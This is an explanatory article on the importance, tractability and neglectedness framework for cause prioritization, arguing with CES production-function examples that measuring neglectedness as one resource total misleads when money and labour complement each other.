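# Complementary inputs as an objection to measuring neglectedness with one number

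## What does neglectedness measure, and why is it given as one number?

Cause prioritization means comparing whole problems, such as malaria, climate change or the risk of engineered pandemics, by how much good further work on each would do. People often do this with the importance, tractability and neglectedness (ITN) framework. Importance is the size of the problem, tractability is how easy it is to make progress on, and neglectedness is how few resources it already receives. The framework comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. Donors use it to choose what to fund, and individuals use it to choose careers.

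People usually report neglectedness as a single total, such as dollars per year or the number of full-time workers. Critics object that this total does not show the mix of resources, and that the mix can matter as much as the amount.

### Origins

The framework began at GiveWell, a charity evaluator, in a research project called GiveWell Labs. The project later became the funder Open Philanthropy, which is now called Coefficient Giving. GiveWell (2013) announced that the project would look for promising causes instead of promising charities. Its staff would ask the same questions about every cause: what the problem is, what anyone could do about it, and who else is working on it. They wanted causes where philanthropic funding and presence were unusually low for the importance and tractability of the problem. The third question arose when the staff tried to assess the Cochrane Collaboration,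 which reviews medical evidence, and found that they first had to survey the other funders around it.

A year later, *Narrowing down U.S. Policy Areas*, by GiveWell's co-founder Holden Karnofsky, listed the criteria as importance, tractability and "crowdedness", the reverse of neglectedness. Karnofsky did not yet give a formula, and said the staff could judge all three only roughly. He treated crowdedness as several questions: how much attention a policy area gets, how much money interest groups spend on it, and how much of the money is philanthropic. An area might have a great deal of academic research but very little think-tank work, which would make it crowded in only one of those respects.

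The single number comes from a mathematical model of work on a research problem of unknown difficulty, which Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, developed in December 2014. *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (Cotton-Barratt, 2014) uses z for the total resources invested so far and assumes that one extra dollar adds k/z to the chance of a solution this year, where k is a constant. If B is the benefit of having the solution a year earlier, the extra dollar is worth kB/z. Cotton-Barratt had not set out to reproduce GiveWell's criteria, but the terms match them. B is the importance, k is the tractability, and 1/z is the neglectedness.

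### The three ratios

80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers with social impact, adopted a quantitative version that Cotton-Barratt had developed. The EA Forum's *ITN framework* entry gives its definitions as ratios:

- importance = good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved
- tractability = percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
- neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra person or dollar

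When the factors are multiplied together, the middle terms cancel, leaving the good done per extra person or dollar, given the resources already there. Economists call this the marginal return. It can differ greatly from the average return. A donor with $1,000 to give needs to know what the next $1,000 will do, and the results of the first billion dollars may be a poor guide.

If a problem receives R dollars, one more dollar raises the total by 100/R per cent. That is 1% if the total is $100 and 0.0001% if it is $1 million. Without the factor of 100, which comes only from using percentages, the neglectedness ratio is 1/R, so it depends only on the total.

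Neglectedness is simple arithmetic, 1/R, where R is the total resources devoted to the problem. The empirical content is all in the tractability ratio, which measures how the problem responds to a percentage increase in those resources. If that response changed a great deal as the total grew, 1/R would be a poor guide to where the next dollar does the most good.

### Why divide by the total?

Most fields show diminishing returns, meaning that each further unit of resources does less good than the one before. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* explains that this happens because people take the best opportunities first. Mass immunisation of children is extremely effective, but governments and large foundations already pay for much of it, so a new donor is less likely to find a highly cost-effective opportunity there.

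Diminishing returns imply only that the marginal return falls as the total grows. For it to fall exactly as 1/R, returns have to be logarithmic, which means that every doubling of the total does an equal amount of good. Going from $1 million to $2 million then achieves as much as going from $100 million to $200 million, so each dollar in the second case does a hundredth as much good. In symbols, if the good done is G = c ln R, with c constant, the marginal return is dG/dR = c/R. Conversely, Moorhouse (2024) points out in *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* that if importance and tractability stay constant while resources grow, progress must be logarithmic in the total. Ranking problems by 1/R with those two factors held fixed therefore assumes logarithmic returns.

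Suppose Problems A and B are equally important and tractable. Solving either one completely would give people a million years of healthy life, and a 1% increase in resources would solve 0.01% of either. Problem A receives $10 million a year and Problem B receives $100 million.

| | Problem A | Problem B |
|---|---|---|
| Current total | $10 million | $100 million |
| Increase from an extra $100,000 | 1% | 0.1% |
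| Share of the problem solved | 0.01% | 0.001% |
| Healthy years gained | 100 | 10 |

The same gift does ten times as much good in A as in B, and the whole difference comes from the total resources each problem already has. Doubling those resources would gain about 6,900 healthy years for either problem, but it would cost $10 million in A and $100 million in B.

Cotton-Barratt offers an explanation for why areas that contain many separate problems would follow this logarithmic pattern. Suppose that the problems' difficulties range over several orders of magnitude and that harder problems are not generally more valuable. Ten might cost about $1 million each to solve, ten more about $10 million each, and another ten about $100 million each. Each batch would then cost ten times as much as the last and yield roughly the same benefit.

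Cotton-Barratt also modelled a field of 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the one before, with effort spread evenly over all the unsolved ones. Raising total effort from 1,000 to 2,000 units cut the marginal return by a factor of about 1.4, compared with 2 under the logarithmic rule. With 200 problems the factor was 1.9. The rule can fail near the beginning or end of a field, but it is a fair approximation over the long middle. In *The law of logarithmic returns*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) found support for it in data on drug approvals, industrial experience curves and the history of research.

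Other curves are in use. Open Philanthropy has described its returns to grantmaking as logarithmic by default, according to *Pareto-Distributed Opportunities Imply Isoelastic Utility* (2024), but modelled GiveWell's returns with a flatter curve. On that curve, doubling the total lowers the marginal return by about 23%, compared with 50% on a logarithmic curve. Feng argues that alternative proteins, such as cultivated meat, follow an S-shaped curve, with returns that rise for a while before they fall. These disagreements are about the curve's shape, and all of the curves still plot returns against a single total.

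In practice, that total strongly affects how problems compare. Kwa (2022) argues in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range* that, if returns are logarithmic, most problems differ in tractability by no more than a factor of 100. Resources vary by more than that. For example, 80,000 Hours puts annual spending at about $300 billion for global health and under $100 million for factory farming, a gap of over a thousandfold. In a less extreme example from Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection*, cancer causes roughly eight times as many deaths as tuberculosis but receives about 100 times as much research money. If deaths measured importance and the two diseases were equally tractable, an extra research dollar would do about twelve times as much good on tuberculosis.

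### What goes into the total?

80,000 Hours writes that a unit of resources "could be a year of labour or a dollar of donations ...". This assumes that labour and donations fit on one scale, which the organisation's scoring table provides. Two points represent a tenfold difference, so users can add the scores for the different factors instead of multiplying the factors.

| Neglectedness score | Annual spending | Full-time staff | Active supporters |
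|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | $100,000 or less | 1 or fewer | 1,000 or fewer |
| 10 | $1 million | 10 | 10,000 |
| 8 | $10 million | 100 | 100,000 |
| 6 | $100 million | 1,000 | 1 million |
| 4 | $1 billion | 10,000 | 10 million |
| 2 | $10 billion | 100,000 | 100 million |
| 0 | $100 billion | 1 million | 1 billion |

Reading across a row gives the exchange rates: one full-time worker counts as $100,000 a year, and one supporter as $100. When a problem receives several kinds of input, 80,000 Hours tells users to take the column with the lowest score, since most of the resources will be there. Its example is a problem with $10 billion a year and 1,000 full-time workers, where the money dominates. (The article scores this at 4, although its own table gives $10 billion a 2.)

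The rule is a reasonable shortcut to the sum. At $100,000 each, 1,000 workers come to $100 million, which is 1% of $10 billion. Even when the two columns are equal, ignoring one shifts the score by only about 0.6 of a point. But the rule gives a problem with $10 billion and 1,000 workers the same score as one with $10 billion and 100,000 workers.

Assessors usually use wages to convert between people and money. They multiply a headcount by the yearly cost of a worker, or divide a budget by a salary to get what economists call the effective number of researchers, the number of scientists the budget could employ if it paid for nothing else. In an example from Clancy's *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, an industry that spends $80 million on research at a salary of $80,000 has 1,000 effective researchers, though it employs only 500 if half the money goes to other inputs.

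Assessors also have to decide whose resources count. 80,000 Hours usually counts only direct effort, by people consciously trying to solve the problem. This leaves out general biomedical research, which probably accounts for much of the progress against ageing. The solvability score (the organisation's name for tractability) is supposed to correct for this. Coefficient Giving considers attention and resources from donors, businesses and governments, but its figure for lead poisoning, $10–15 million a year before it launched a fund in 2024, covers philanthropy alone. The unit also changes from problem to problem. 80,000 Hours' current guide, *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, compares climate change with engineered pandemics by investment, but describes work on AI alignment and control by a headcount of about 1,000.

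Cotton-Barratt's formula does not account for the mix of inputs either. For a rough first estimate of the value of nuclear fusion research, Cotton-Barratt assumed annual spending of $5 billion, an annual benefit of $1,000 billion from success, and a 50% chance of succeeding by the time the world has spent 100 times as much as it has today. This gave $22 of benefit for each extra dollar. The estimate would be the same whether most of the $5 billion paid for physicists or for reactors. Cotton-Barratt concedes that labour is less flexible than money and that not all resources are monetary, but treats these as limits of a first approximation and leaves them out of the model.

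### Inputs that need one another

Two inputs are complements if having more of one makes the other more useful, and substitutes if one can replace the other. For a bus company, buses and drivers are complements, while two makes of bus are substitutes. Most pairs of inputs are somewhere in between.

Suppose a bus and a driver each cost $50,000 a year. One company has 50 buses and 50 drivers, and another has 90 buses and 10 drivers, so both spend $5 million a year. A new driver would put an idle bus on the road at the second company but would have nothing to drive at the first. Someone who knew only the two totals would consider the companies equally well supplied and expect a new driver to add the same amount at either.

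The objection to measuring neglectedness with one number is that money, researchers, computing power and public attention may complement one another. The value of one more researcher then depends on how much money and computing power each researcher already has. Two problems with equal total resources can therefore offer very different returns to one more researcher, and the returns to one more dollar can also differ. A ranking by 1/R does not reflect these differences because it adds the inputs together before comparing problems. This would be true even if returns to the total were perfectly logarithmic.

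The anonymous EA Forum post *A formalization of negelectness and it's implications* [sic] argues that a field with plenty of money but few skilled people should not be called "somewhat neglected", because it needs talent in particular. The post compares a malaria-net programme that has 100 units of capital and 10 of labour with a carbon-reduction programme that has 30 of each. The carbon programme is more neglected by simple totals, with 60 units against 110. But under a standard economic formula in which labour and capital each make the other more productive, an extra unit of labour adds about 158 units of output to the malaria programme and 50 to the carbon programme, so the malaria programme is the better place for the next worker.

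The example uses invented numbers and holds the amounts of labour and capital fixed. The bus company with 90 buses and 10 drivers could sell some buses and use the proceeds to hire drivers. If it could do so quickly and at the going wage, its shortage would soon disappear, and an outsider could again learn most of what they need to know from the $5 million total.

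## What goes wrong when inputs that need one another are added up?

A single total misleads most when a field cannot exchange one resource for another and has to work with whatever mix it has.

Ranking problems by 1/R assumes that every unit of resources is interchangeable with every other. This is nearly true of dollars, so the assumption causes less trouble for donors than for people choosing a career. An immunologist cannot do a lobbyist's job, and most problems need several kinds of worker at once. Someone choosing a career therefore learns more from knowing which roles a field cannot fill than from an estimate of how the field responds to extra people in general.

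According to the EA Forum entry, 80,000 Hours published its three ratios in April 2016. Five months earlier, its *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (2015) made a version of the objection, on the grounds that labour and capital are imperfect substitutes. It counts a cause as constrained by a type of talent if one more paid worker with that talent would create much more progress than a donation equal to the worker's salary.

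The article gives examples of a shortage of good researchers and a shortage of money. Four professors of biomedical research told the organisation how much annual funding they would trade for an especially good researcher. The lowest answer was around £100,000, and two were in the millions. Vegan advocacy charities, according to Jon Bockman of Animal Charity Evaluators, had plenty of keen volunteers but not enough money to employ them. Four professors are a small sample, and their answers concern an exceptional researcher, while a field's next recruit is likely to be more ordinary. Still, a donor could not tell from one total which of these shortages a field had.

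*A formalization of negelectness and it’s implications* puts the objection in terms of a production function, a formula that gives a field's output from the amounts of its inputs:

u = A · f(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

Here u is the output, the x's are inputs such as talent, money, political capital and ideas, and A is how productively the field uses them. The anonymous author understands the usual view of neglectedness to be that inputs have diminishing returns while each unit of output is worth the same. The author accepts that returns may well diminish, but the objection requires only that the value of one input depends on the amounts of the others.

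In the post's example, the next worker adds more to the malaria-net programme (158 units of output) than to the carbon programme. But an extra unit of capital adds more to the carbon programme (50 units) than to the malaria programme (about 16). The worker should go to malaria and the donor should give to carbon, so no single ranking of the two programmes can be right for both.

The author also suggests that, other things equal, most resources should go where the difference between inputs is greatest, but this rule is too simple. In the post's own formula, the value of an extra worker depends on the ratio of capital to labour, not the difference between them. A programme with 20 units of capital and 2 of labour would gain the same 158 units from another worker as one with 100 and 10. Some work may also need much more of one input than the other. 80,000 Hours cites an argument that the Against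 Malaria Foundation, which pays for bed nets, needs only a couple of people to run it but can absorb millions of dollars. The post's example gives labour and capital equal weight. If capital had nine times the weight of labour, an extra worker would add about 79 units and an extra unit of capital about 71, so the programme would have no real shortage of either.

### From perfect substitutes to fixed proportions

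The malaria example has one particular degree of substitution built into it. Economists use the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function when they want to vary that degree. With equal weights on money M and labour L, output is

Y = (½M^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. The inputs are complements if σ is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1. The marginal return to labour divided by the marginal return to money is (M/L)^(1/σ), so a lower σ raises the relative marginal return to whichever input is scarcer.

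Suppose Field A has 90 units of money and 10 of labour, and a unit of either costs $100,000 a year. One unit of labour is a full-time worker, and one unit of money buys $100,000 worth of anything else. Let the good done be the natural logarithm of output, G = ln Y, so that a marginal return of 0.01 means one more unit raises output by about 1%.

Field A's total is 100, so 1/R gives a return of 0.01 to any extra unit. The CES function gives the following, for a field that cannot turn its money into workers:

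| Elasticity of substitution | Output of A | Return to labour | Return to money | Labour ÷ money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 50 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 2 | 40 | 0.025 | 0.0083 | 3 |
| 1 | 30 | 0.05 | 0.0056 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 18 | 0.09 | 0.0011 | 81 |
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 10 | 0.1 | 0 | no limit |

If the inputs are perfect substitutes, output is the average of M and L, so only the total matters and 1/R is exactly right. At an elasticity of 1, output is √(ML), the type of formula in the malaria example, and a 1% increase in either input raises output by half a per cent, whatever the mix. Adding one worker increases A's labour by 10% and its output by 5%, while adding one unit of money increases A's money by 1.1% and its output by 0.56%.

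At an elasticity of 0.5, the function becomes 2ML/(M + L). Field A produces 18 units, and no amount of extra money from donors could raise its output above 20. Adding 1.25 workers would raise it to 20 with no new money.

The CES function assumes that σ is the same for every mix of inputs, which may not be true. Matthew Barnett, writing for the research group Epoch AI, used the shift to remote work during the COVID pandemic to estimate how easily tasks that AI can automate could replace those that it cannot. *Comment on Barnett (2025)* warns that growth could still hit a bottleneck even if such local elasticities, measured near the current mix, are high. Similarly, a research field that copes well with losing a tenth of its staff might still cope badly with losing nine-tenths.

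### A ranking that reverses

Now add two balanced fields, B with 50 units of each input and E with 100 of each. With an elasticity of 0.5, the three compare as follows:

| | Field A | Field B | Field E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 90 | 50 | 100 |
| Labour | 10 | 50 | 100 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Return according to 1/R | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| Actual return to labour | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
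| Actual return to money | 0.0011 | 0.01 | 0.005 |

A worker does nine times as much good in A as in B, and a donor does nine times as much good in B as in A. Adding up the inputs hides this difference, because A and B have the same total and are therefore rated equally neglected.

Field E receives twice as much as A, so 1/R implies that an extra unit of any input does half as much good in E as in A. This ranks the fields wrongly for money, since a donation to E does about 4.5 times as much good as one to A. The ranking is right for labour, but a worker does 18 times as much good in A as in E, rather than twice as much.

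The reversal depends on the elasticity and on A's mix of money and labour. At an elasticity of 1, money still does slightly more good in A than in E (0.0056 against 0.005), and E overtakes A only when the elasticity falls below about 0.92. If A had 70 units of money and 30 of labour, the elasticity would have to be below about 0.58. So a donor needs some idea of both to know whether the total is misleading. People discussing neglectedness often skip that step. A commenter on *Everything is neglected*, an EA Forum post, complains that people compare a big number with a small one without asking whether either informs anyone's decision at the margin.

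### The corrected formula

A formula for the return to a single input takes three steps. If a field has an amount xᵢ of some input, one more unit raises that amount by the proportion 1/xᵢ. The input's output elasticity, εᵢ, is the percentage rise in output when the input rises by 1% and the others stay fixed, so output rises by the proportion εᵢ/xᵢ. With logarithmic value, the proportional rise in output is the value gained. In symbols:

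∂G/∂xᵢ = εᵢ / xᵢ

If a problem's importance multiplies everything by a constant c, the return on input i is cεᵢ/xᵢ. This is still importance times tractability times neglectedness, but each input has its own tractability, εᵢ, and neglectedness, 1/xᵢ.

In Field A, at an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, the output elasticity is 0.9 for labour and 0.1 for money. The formula gives 0.9/10 = 0.09 for labour and 0.1/90 = 0.0011 for money, as in the table.

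The formula also gives the error from using 1/R, since an input's true return is 1/R multiplied by its output elasticity and divided by its expenditure share (its fraction of the total). Labour in Field A has an elasticity of 0.9 and a share of 0.1, so its true return is nine times 1/R. For money, these two values are swapped, so the true return is one ninth of 1/R.

Overestimating a return can be a worse error than underestimating it. In a field where doubling every input exactly doubles output, the output elasticities add up to 1. If no input reduces output, no elasticity can be higher than 1, so the return to labour in A can be at most ten times what 1/R gives. But the return to money can be any fraction of what 1/R gives, down to zero. People who bring a field more of what it already has in plenty are therefore most at risk of a serious mistake.

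A defender of the three ratios could reply that multiplying them gives the right answer by definition. Oesterheld (2017), in *Complications in evaluating neglectedness*, accepts that the product equals expected value under certain idealised definitions, but adds that the factors then stop being a heuristic and that people probably do not use them that way. In Field A, an assessor who kept the single total would have to give labour a tractability 81 times that of money. That difference between two inputs to one field is nearly as large as the hundredfold range Kwa estimated for most problems. An assessor who knew both tractabilities would already know everything that matters about the mix, and could not have learned any of it from the total. Oesterheld holds that easily measured versions of neglectedness matter only as proxies for how good the remaining opportunities are.

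Two inputs may still be too few. In a note added to its talent-gap article in 2019, 80,000 Hours said that naming the specific skills a problem lacks is much more useful than talking about talent in general. Benjamin Todd, one of its co-founders, later said that the effective altruism community mainly lacked "specific skills and capacity", including the management needed to train people, according to the EA Forum entry *Constraints on effective altruism*.

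A field that looks balanced can still have such a shortage. Suppose that B's 50 workers are 45 junior researchers and 5 managers, that the two groups also complement each other with an elasticity of 0.5, and that 25 of each would be ideal. The 50 workers then do as much work as 18 evenly split workers would. One more manager has a return of 0.13, one more junior researcher 0.0016, and one more unit of money 0.0053. All three returns were 0.01 when all workers counted as the same.

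### Does other people's money make a researcher more useful?

If all inputs are added into one total, each dollar that someone else gives makes the next researcher less valuable. After a conversation with Karnofsky, 80,000 Hours reports that large pools of funding in climate policy might create greater opportunities for talented people, which suggests the opposite. Which is right depends on the elasticity of substitution between funding and labor.

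Extra money has two effects on the value of a worker. It gives the worker more to work with, so the worker adds more output. It also raises the output that the field already has, and with logarithmic value an extra unit of output is worth less when there is more of it. To compare the two effects, differentiate the marginal return to labour with respect to money:

∂²G/∂L∂M = −ρ(ML)^(ρ−1) / (M^ρ + L^ρ)²

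Apart from −ρ, everything on the right is positive, and ρ is negative when the elasticity of substitution, σ, is below 1. Other people's money therefore raises the value of a researcher if σ is below 1, makes no difference if σ is exactly 1, and lowers it if σ is above 1.

For a field with 10 workers and different amounts of money, the return to one more worker is:

| Elasticity of substitution | 10 units of money | 30 units | 90 units |
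|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.037 | 0.025 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.075 | 0.09 |

A field can be short of workers even though its funding has made each of them less valuable. At an elasticity of 2, a worker in Field A is worth three times as much as a unit of money, but would be worth twice their current value if the field had only 10 units of money. The biomedical professors' preference for a good researcher over a large grant, and survey answers like it, therefore do not show that funding has raised the value of researchers.

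The effect is also fairly small where it exists. At an elasticity of 0.5, nine times as much money raises the return to a worker from 0.05 to 0.09, and unlimited money would raise it only to 0.1. A worker is so valuable in Field A mainly because the field has just 10 of them.

The threshold of 1 for σ assumes that value is logarithmic in output. More generally, if the value of an extra unit of output Y is proportional to Y^(−η), other people's money raises the value of a researcher whenever σ is below 1/η. Logarithmic value corresponds to an η of 1, and flatter curves have a lower η. For the curve Open Philanthropy used for GiveWell's returns, η is about 0.38, so the threshold is about 2.7.

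If value is proportional to output, there is no threshold, and more money always increases the value of the researcher's contribution unless the two are perfect substitutes. The malaria example makes this assumption. If the programme's capital rose from 100 to 1,000, the output added by one more worker would rise from 158 units to 500. If value were instead logarithmic in output, the value added by that worker would stay at 0.05.

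Better methods work in a similar way to extra inputs. *A formalization of negelectness and it's implications* suggests that ideas from effective altruism could raise A, the productivity of the money and talent already devoted to climate change. 80,000 Hours similarly argues for working in government, because civil servants often oversee budgets of tens of millions of dollars a year, so a slightly more able official could improve a lot of spending. If value is proportional to output, a 1% improvement in productivity is worth more in a larger field. If value is logarithmic in output, the improvement is worth about 0.01 in any field, because ln(A·f) = ln A + ln f. A commenter on the formalization also noted that newcomers' ideas may add little to work on climate change, because it already attracts so much attention and so many ideas.

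### When only a package helps

At an elasticity of 0, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, like buses and drivers, and output equals the smaller of M and L. In Field A, 80 units of money then go unused. Adding a worker would put some of that money to use and yield a return of 0.1, while adding a unit of money would yield nothing. This is the limiting case, and real fields may never be this strict.

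Field B has 50 units each of money and labor, all in use. One more unit of money achieves nothing by itself because no worker is free to use it, and one more worker achieves nothing because there is no spare money to work with. If both are added, output rises from 50 to 51 and value rises by about 0.02, which is 0.01 per unit. So 1/R gives the correct return to the two contributions together, although either would be worthless alone.

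If the donor and the worker each considered only what they would add alone, both would go elsewhere and the field would lose a worthwhile contribution. They have to plan together, or one has to commit first and trust the other to follow. They also cannot each take full credit for the gain of 0.02. It would disappear if either of them left, so crediting each with all of it would give a total of 0.04.

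When the elasticity is 0.5, a small contribution of either input to B helps on its own, returning 0.01 per unit. A large contribution of only one input helps less than the total implies. Adding 50 workers and no money raises the total from 100 to 150, which implies a gain in value of 0.41, but the actual gain is 0.29. Doubling both inputs raises value by 0.69, as the total implies. A large funder could therefore unbalance a well-balanced field by giving to it.

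### Set-up costs and increasing returns

Low totals can mislead for reasons unrelated to the mix of inputs. *A cause can be too neglected* (saulius, 2020) discusses animal welfare issues that seemingly nobody was working on: baitfish, fish stocking and rodents bred to feed pet snakes. Someone starting on such an issue has to build up knowledge from scratch, probably found an organisation staffed by beginners, and persuade supporters to care about a problem they have never heard of. The first resources may therefore achieve very little directly, and later ones much more, so saulius no longer thinks this neglect is purely an advantage.

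In an interview that saulius quotes, the philosopher William MacAskill describes the result as an S-shaped curve. His example is war between great powers, where people agree that the problem is important but do not know what to do about it. Early work goes into finding out where anyone can contribute, and returns rise during that period. *Against neglectedness*, a 2017 post by the EA Forum user Arepo, adds that neglectedness does not apply to causes where work does comparatively little good until all its parts are combined at the end.

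Ordinary firms tend to outgrow increasing returns. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact*, a 2018 post by sbehmer, explains that a firm with increasing returns can expand, lower its costs and take customers from competitors until the increasing returns run out. A charity in the same position would have to persuade donors that it would do more good per dollar if it were larger, which is hard to show. Increasing returns could therefore last longer in charitable work than in business.

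These problems can all arise with a single input. Suppose a project needs 20 units of money before it produces anything, and has only 5. By 1/R, the next unit should return 0.2, but it achieves nothing until another 14 arrive. More money would fix this, whereas Field A, at an elasticity of 0.5, would stay below an output of 20 however much money it received.

Inputs can also complement each other without any set-up costs. Doubling both inputs in Fields A, B and E exactly doubles their output at every elasticity in the examples, and the ranking of A and E for donors still reverses.

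MichaelStJules, commenting on saulius's post, proposed measuring neglectedness by the percentage increase in resources from an investment of a given size, so that a funder could see whether a large grant would get past the set-up costs. This measure does not account for the mix of inputs, because a large grant of money and a large group of recruits could increase the total by the same percentage but have very different effects.

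The main argument in sbehmer's post is another objection, which applies even when there is only one resource. If other funders are well informed and share your values, they will already have moved their money to the best opportunities, so a cause may have very little funding because its returns are low. Separate totals for money and labour would not solve this problem, since good researchers may also have had good reasons to stay away.

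Set-up costs can be hard to separate from missing complements in practice. Another commenter on saulius's post, matthewp, doubted that total benefit depends on a single variable called "invested resources". matthewp recommended listing the concrete things a successful intervention would need, such as newly trained PhDs, and thought the list would reveal the same obstacles that saulius had described. Several of those obstacles do look like missing inputs. A new organisation with money and eager staff but no experienced mentors is short of expertise, and in a CES function with an elasticity of substitution of 1 or less, output is zero if any one input is missing.

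The anonymous formalisation also covers both kinds of effect. Besides its argument about money and talent, it mentions that workers can specialise more as a field grows, and that universities may start teaching a subject only once enough people work on it. More people alone could produce those gains. A funder who sees a field achieve little with its first few million dollars therefore has to find out which problem the field has. If the field has not yet covered its set-up costs, the funder should give enough to cover them or give nothing. If it has plenty of money but nobody experienced to lead the work, a larger grant will do little unless it also brings in such people.

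## When is a single total still accurate enough?

The best defence of the single total starts from the fact that a grant can supply a field with the experienced leaders it lacks, if such people are for hire and the grant is large enough to pay them. People chose the field's mix of inputs, and they could usually have spent the same budget on a different mix. If they chose well and could buy every input at a steady price, an extra dollar does the same good whichever input it buys, and 1/R measures that good correctly.

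### Why good spending makes the total exact

Suppose a field has a budget of R dollars and can buy any amount xᵢ of each input at a fixed price pᵢ. It wants the mix with the highest output Y. At that mix, the last dollar spent on each input must add the same output, since otherwise the field could gain by moving a dollar from one input to another. Call this common gain λ. One unit of input i costs pᵢ dollars, so it adds

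∂Y/∂xᵢ = λpᵢ

Multiplying both sides by xᵢ/Y turns the left-hand side into the input's output elasticity:

εᵢ = λpᵢxᵢ / Y

If doubling every input exactly doubles output, the output elasticities add up to 1. Spending on all the inputs adds up to R, so λR/Y must also be 1, which leaves

εᵢ = pᵢxᵢ / R

The right-hand side is the input's expenditure share. An input's true return is 1/R times its output elasticity divided by its expenditure share, so when the elasticity equals the share, a dollar spent on any input returns exactly 1/R.

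This derivation does not use the elasticity of substitution. The elasticity determines which mix of inputs is best and how much output a field loses by using a different mix, but it does not affect the return to the next dollar when the field already has the best mix.

Perfect complements need a separate argument because their output elasticities are not defined at the best mix. Adding a bus without a driver doesn't increase output, but removing a bus reduces it by leaving a driver idle. But a sensible bus company buys buses and drivers together. If a bus and a driver cost $50,000 a year each, a company with R dollars runs R/100,000 buses, so its output is proportional to its total budget, and a gift of $100,000 lets it run one more bus.

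The same goes for people who give their time. If a driver volunteers, the company can hire one fewer driver and use the $50,000 it saves to cover half the cost of another bus and driver. The volunteer is therefore worth one salary, as the total implies, provided the company has a paid driver's post it can leave unfilled.

The level of input prices doesn't make a single total less accurate either. A field with expensive inputs gets less output from each dollar, but a 1% larger budget still buys 1% more of everything, and if value is logarithmic, only that percentage matters. The total becomes less accurate when prices change as the field buys more.

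### Two conditions for adding inputs together

In the 1930s, John Hicks showed that one number can stand for a group of goods if their prices always keep the same ratios to one another. Total spending on the group, valued at those ratios, then behaves exactly like the quantity of a single good. This result, now called the composite commodity theorem, holds for both complements and substitutes. The buyer may divide the money in any way, as long as the size of the budget determines how a sensible buyer will divide it.

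The theorem no longer applies when one price changes relative to the others. If researchers' pay doubles while other prices stay the same, a field that doubles its spending on salaries employs the same number of researchers as before.

Wassily Leontief's condition, from 1947, concerns technology instead of prices. Suppose a field's output depends on senior researchers S, junior researchers J and computing power C. A single index of research labour can replace S and J if the number of juniors it takes to make up for one lost senior does not depend on C. The formula for output can then be written as

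Y = F(g(S, J), C)

where g(S, J) is the index. This works at any prices and however badly the field spends its money. It would fail if more computing made seniors more valuable relative to juniors, because the right way to add up the two kinds of researcher would then depend on how much computing the field had.

Leontief's condition guarantees that an index exists, but the index need not be a headcount or a wage bill. The field with 45 junior researchers and 5 managers met the condition because its funding did not affect the trade-off between the two groups. Its headcount was 50, but its labour index was equivalent to 18 workers split evenly between the two groups. To use a simple sum of dollars as the index, an assessor must rely on Hicks's condition of steady prices and assume that spending in the field is sensible.

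The objection to the single total therefore holds only if the inputs complement one another and the scarce one is hard to buy.

### How expensive would a worker have to be?

Field A has 90 units of money and 10 of labour. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, an extra worker returns 0.09 and an extra unit of money returns 0.0011, while 1/R predicts 0.01 for both. These figures assume A cannot turn money into workers. Suppose instead that it can, at a cost of p units of money per added worker, where one unit is $100,000, the normal yearly cost of a worker.

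A donor who pays for workers gets a return of 0.09/p per unit of money. This is more than the 0.01 predicted from the total as long as p is below 9, or $900,000 a year per worker. Hiring remains the best use of a donation, ahead of adding to the money that A already has in plenty, as long as p is below 81, or $8.1 million a year per worker.

If workers did cost the normal $100,000, a donor could get nine times the predicted return by hiring some. But A could have hired them itself. By spending its 100 units evenly, it would have produced 50 units of output instead of 18. If nobody has corrected a mix like A's, workers may be much harder to get than their salaries suggest, or the field may spend its money badly.

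If each worker cost 81 units of money, A's mix would be exactly right. Its 10 workers would count as 810 units, the total would be 900, and 1/900 is 0.0011, the true return to a unit of money. So a correct single total exists even for Field A, if the assessor values labour at its shadow price, which is what one more worker is worth to the field. The usual total is wrong because it values workers at their wages. But to work out the shadow price, the assessor must already know how scarce labour is, which is what they hoped to learn from the total.

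### Does research money buy more researchers?

Science funding is a good test because governments have sometimes raised it sharply and economists have tracked the effects on pay and employment. Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists and Engineers?*, starts from the identity that if people are the only input, spending E equals the number of researchers N times their wage w. A subsidy raises E, but if N is fixed, the whole increase goes into w. Each firm can still use its subsidy to hire more scientists, but only by taking them from other firms.

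Equipment is easier to buy than people, but Romer notes that it accounted for only 5–7% of university research spending. He adds that a government that wanted more equipment could subsidise it directly for much less.

Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, compared government research spending with the wages of scientific staff in a large US household survey. During the defence build-up of 1980 to 1984, federal research spending rose by 11% as a share of GDP. According to Romer's summary of the results, this raised physicists' pay by 6.2% and aeronautical engineers' pay by 5%, about half the percentage rise in spending. *Rerouting the pork barrel* points out that mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who did little defence work, got no such rise. A general boom in engineers' pay is therefore an unlikely explanation. Goolsbee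 concluded that the usual estimates of what research subsidies achieve may be 30–50% too high. The higher wages also raise costs for firms that receive no subsidy, which pushes out some of their research.

Later evidence points the other way. In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019) studied 26 industries in OECD countries over 23 years, along with more than 12,000 French firms. Because governments may give research money to industries that are already growing or struggling, they used only variation in funding from national changes in defence research, which mostly follow wars and politics. A 10% increase in government-funded research raised the number of research staff by about 5.6% across the OECD industries and by 3.9% in French ones. Private research spending rose by similar amounts. The effect on researchers' pay was positive but too imprecise to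 distinguish from zero. In the version published later, the increase in private research spending was 5–6%.

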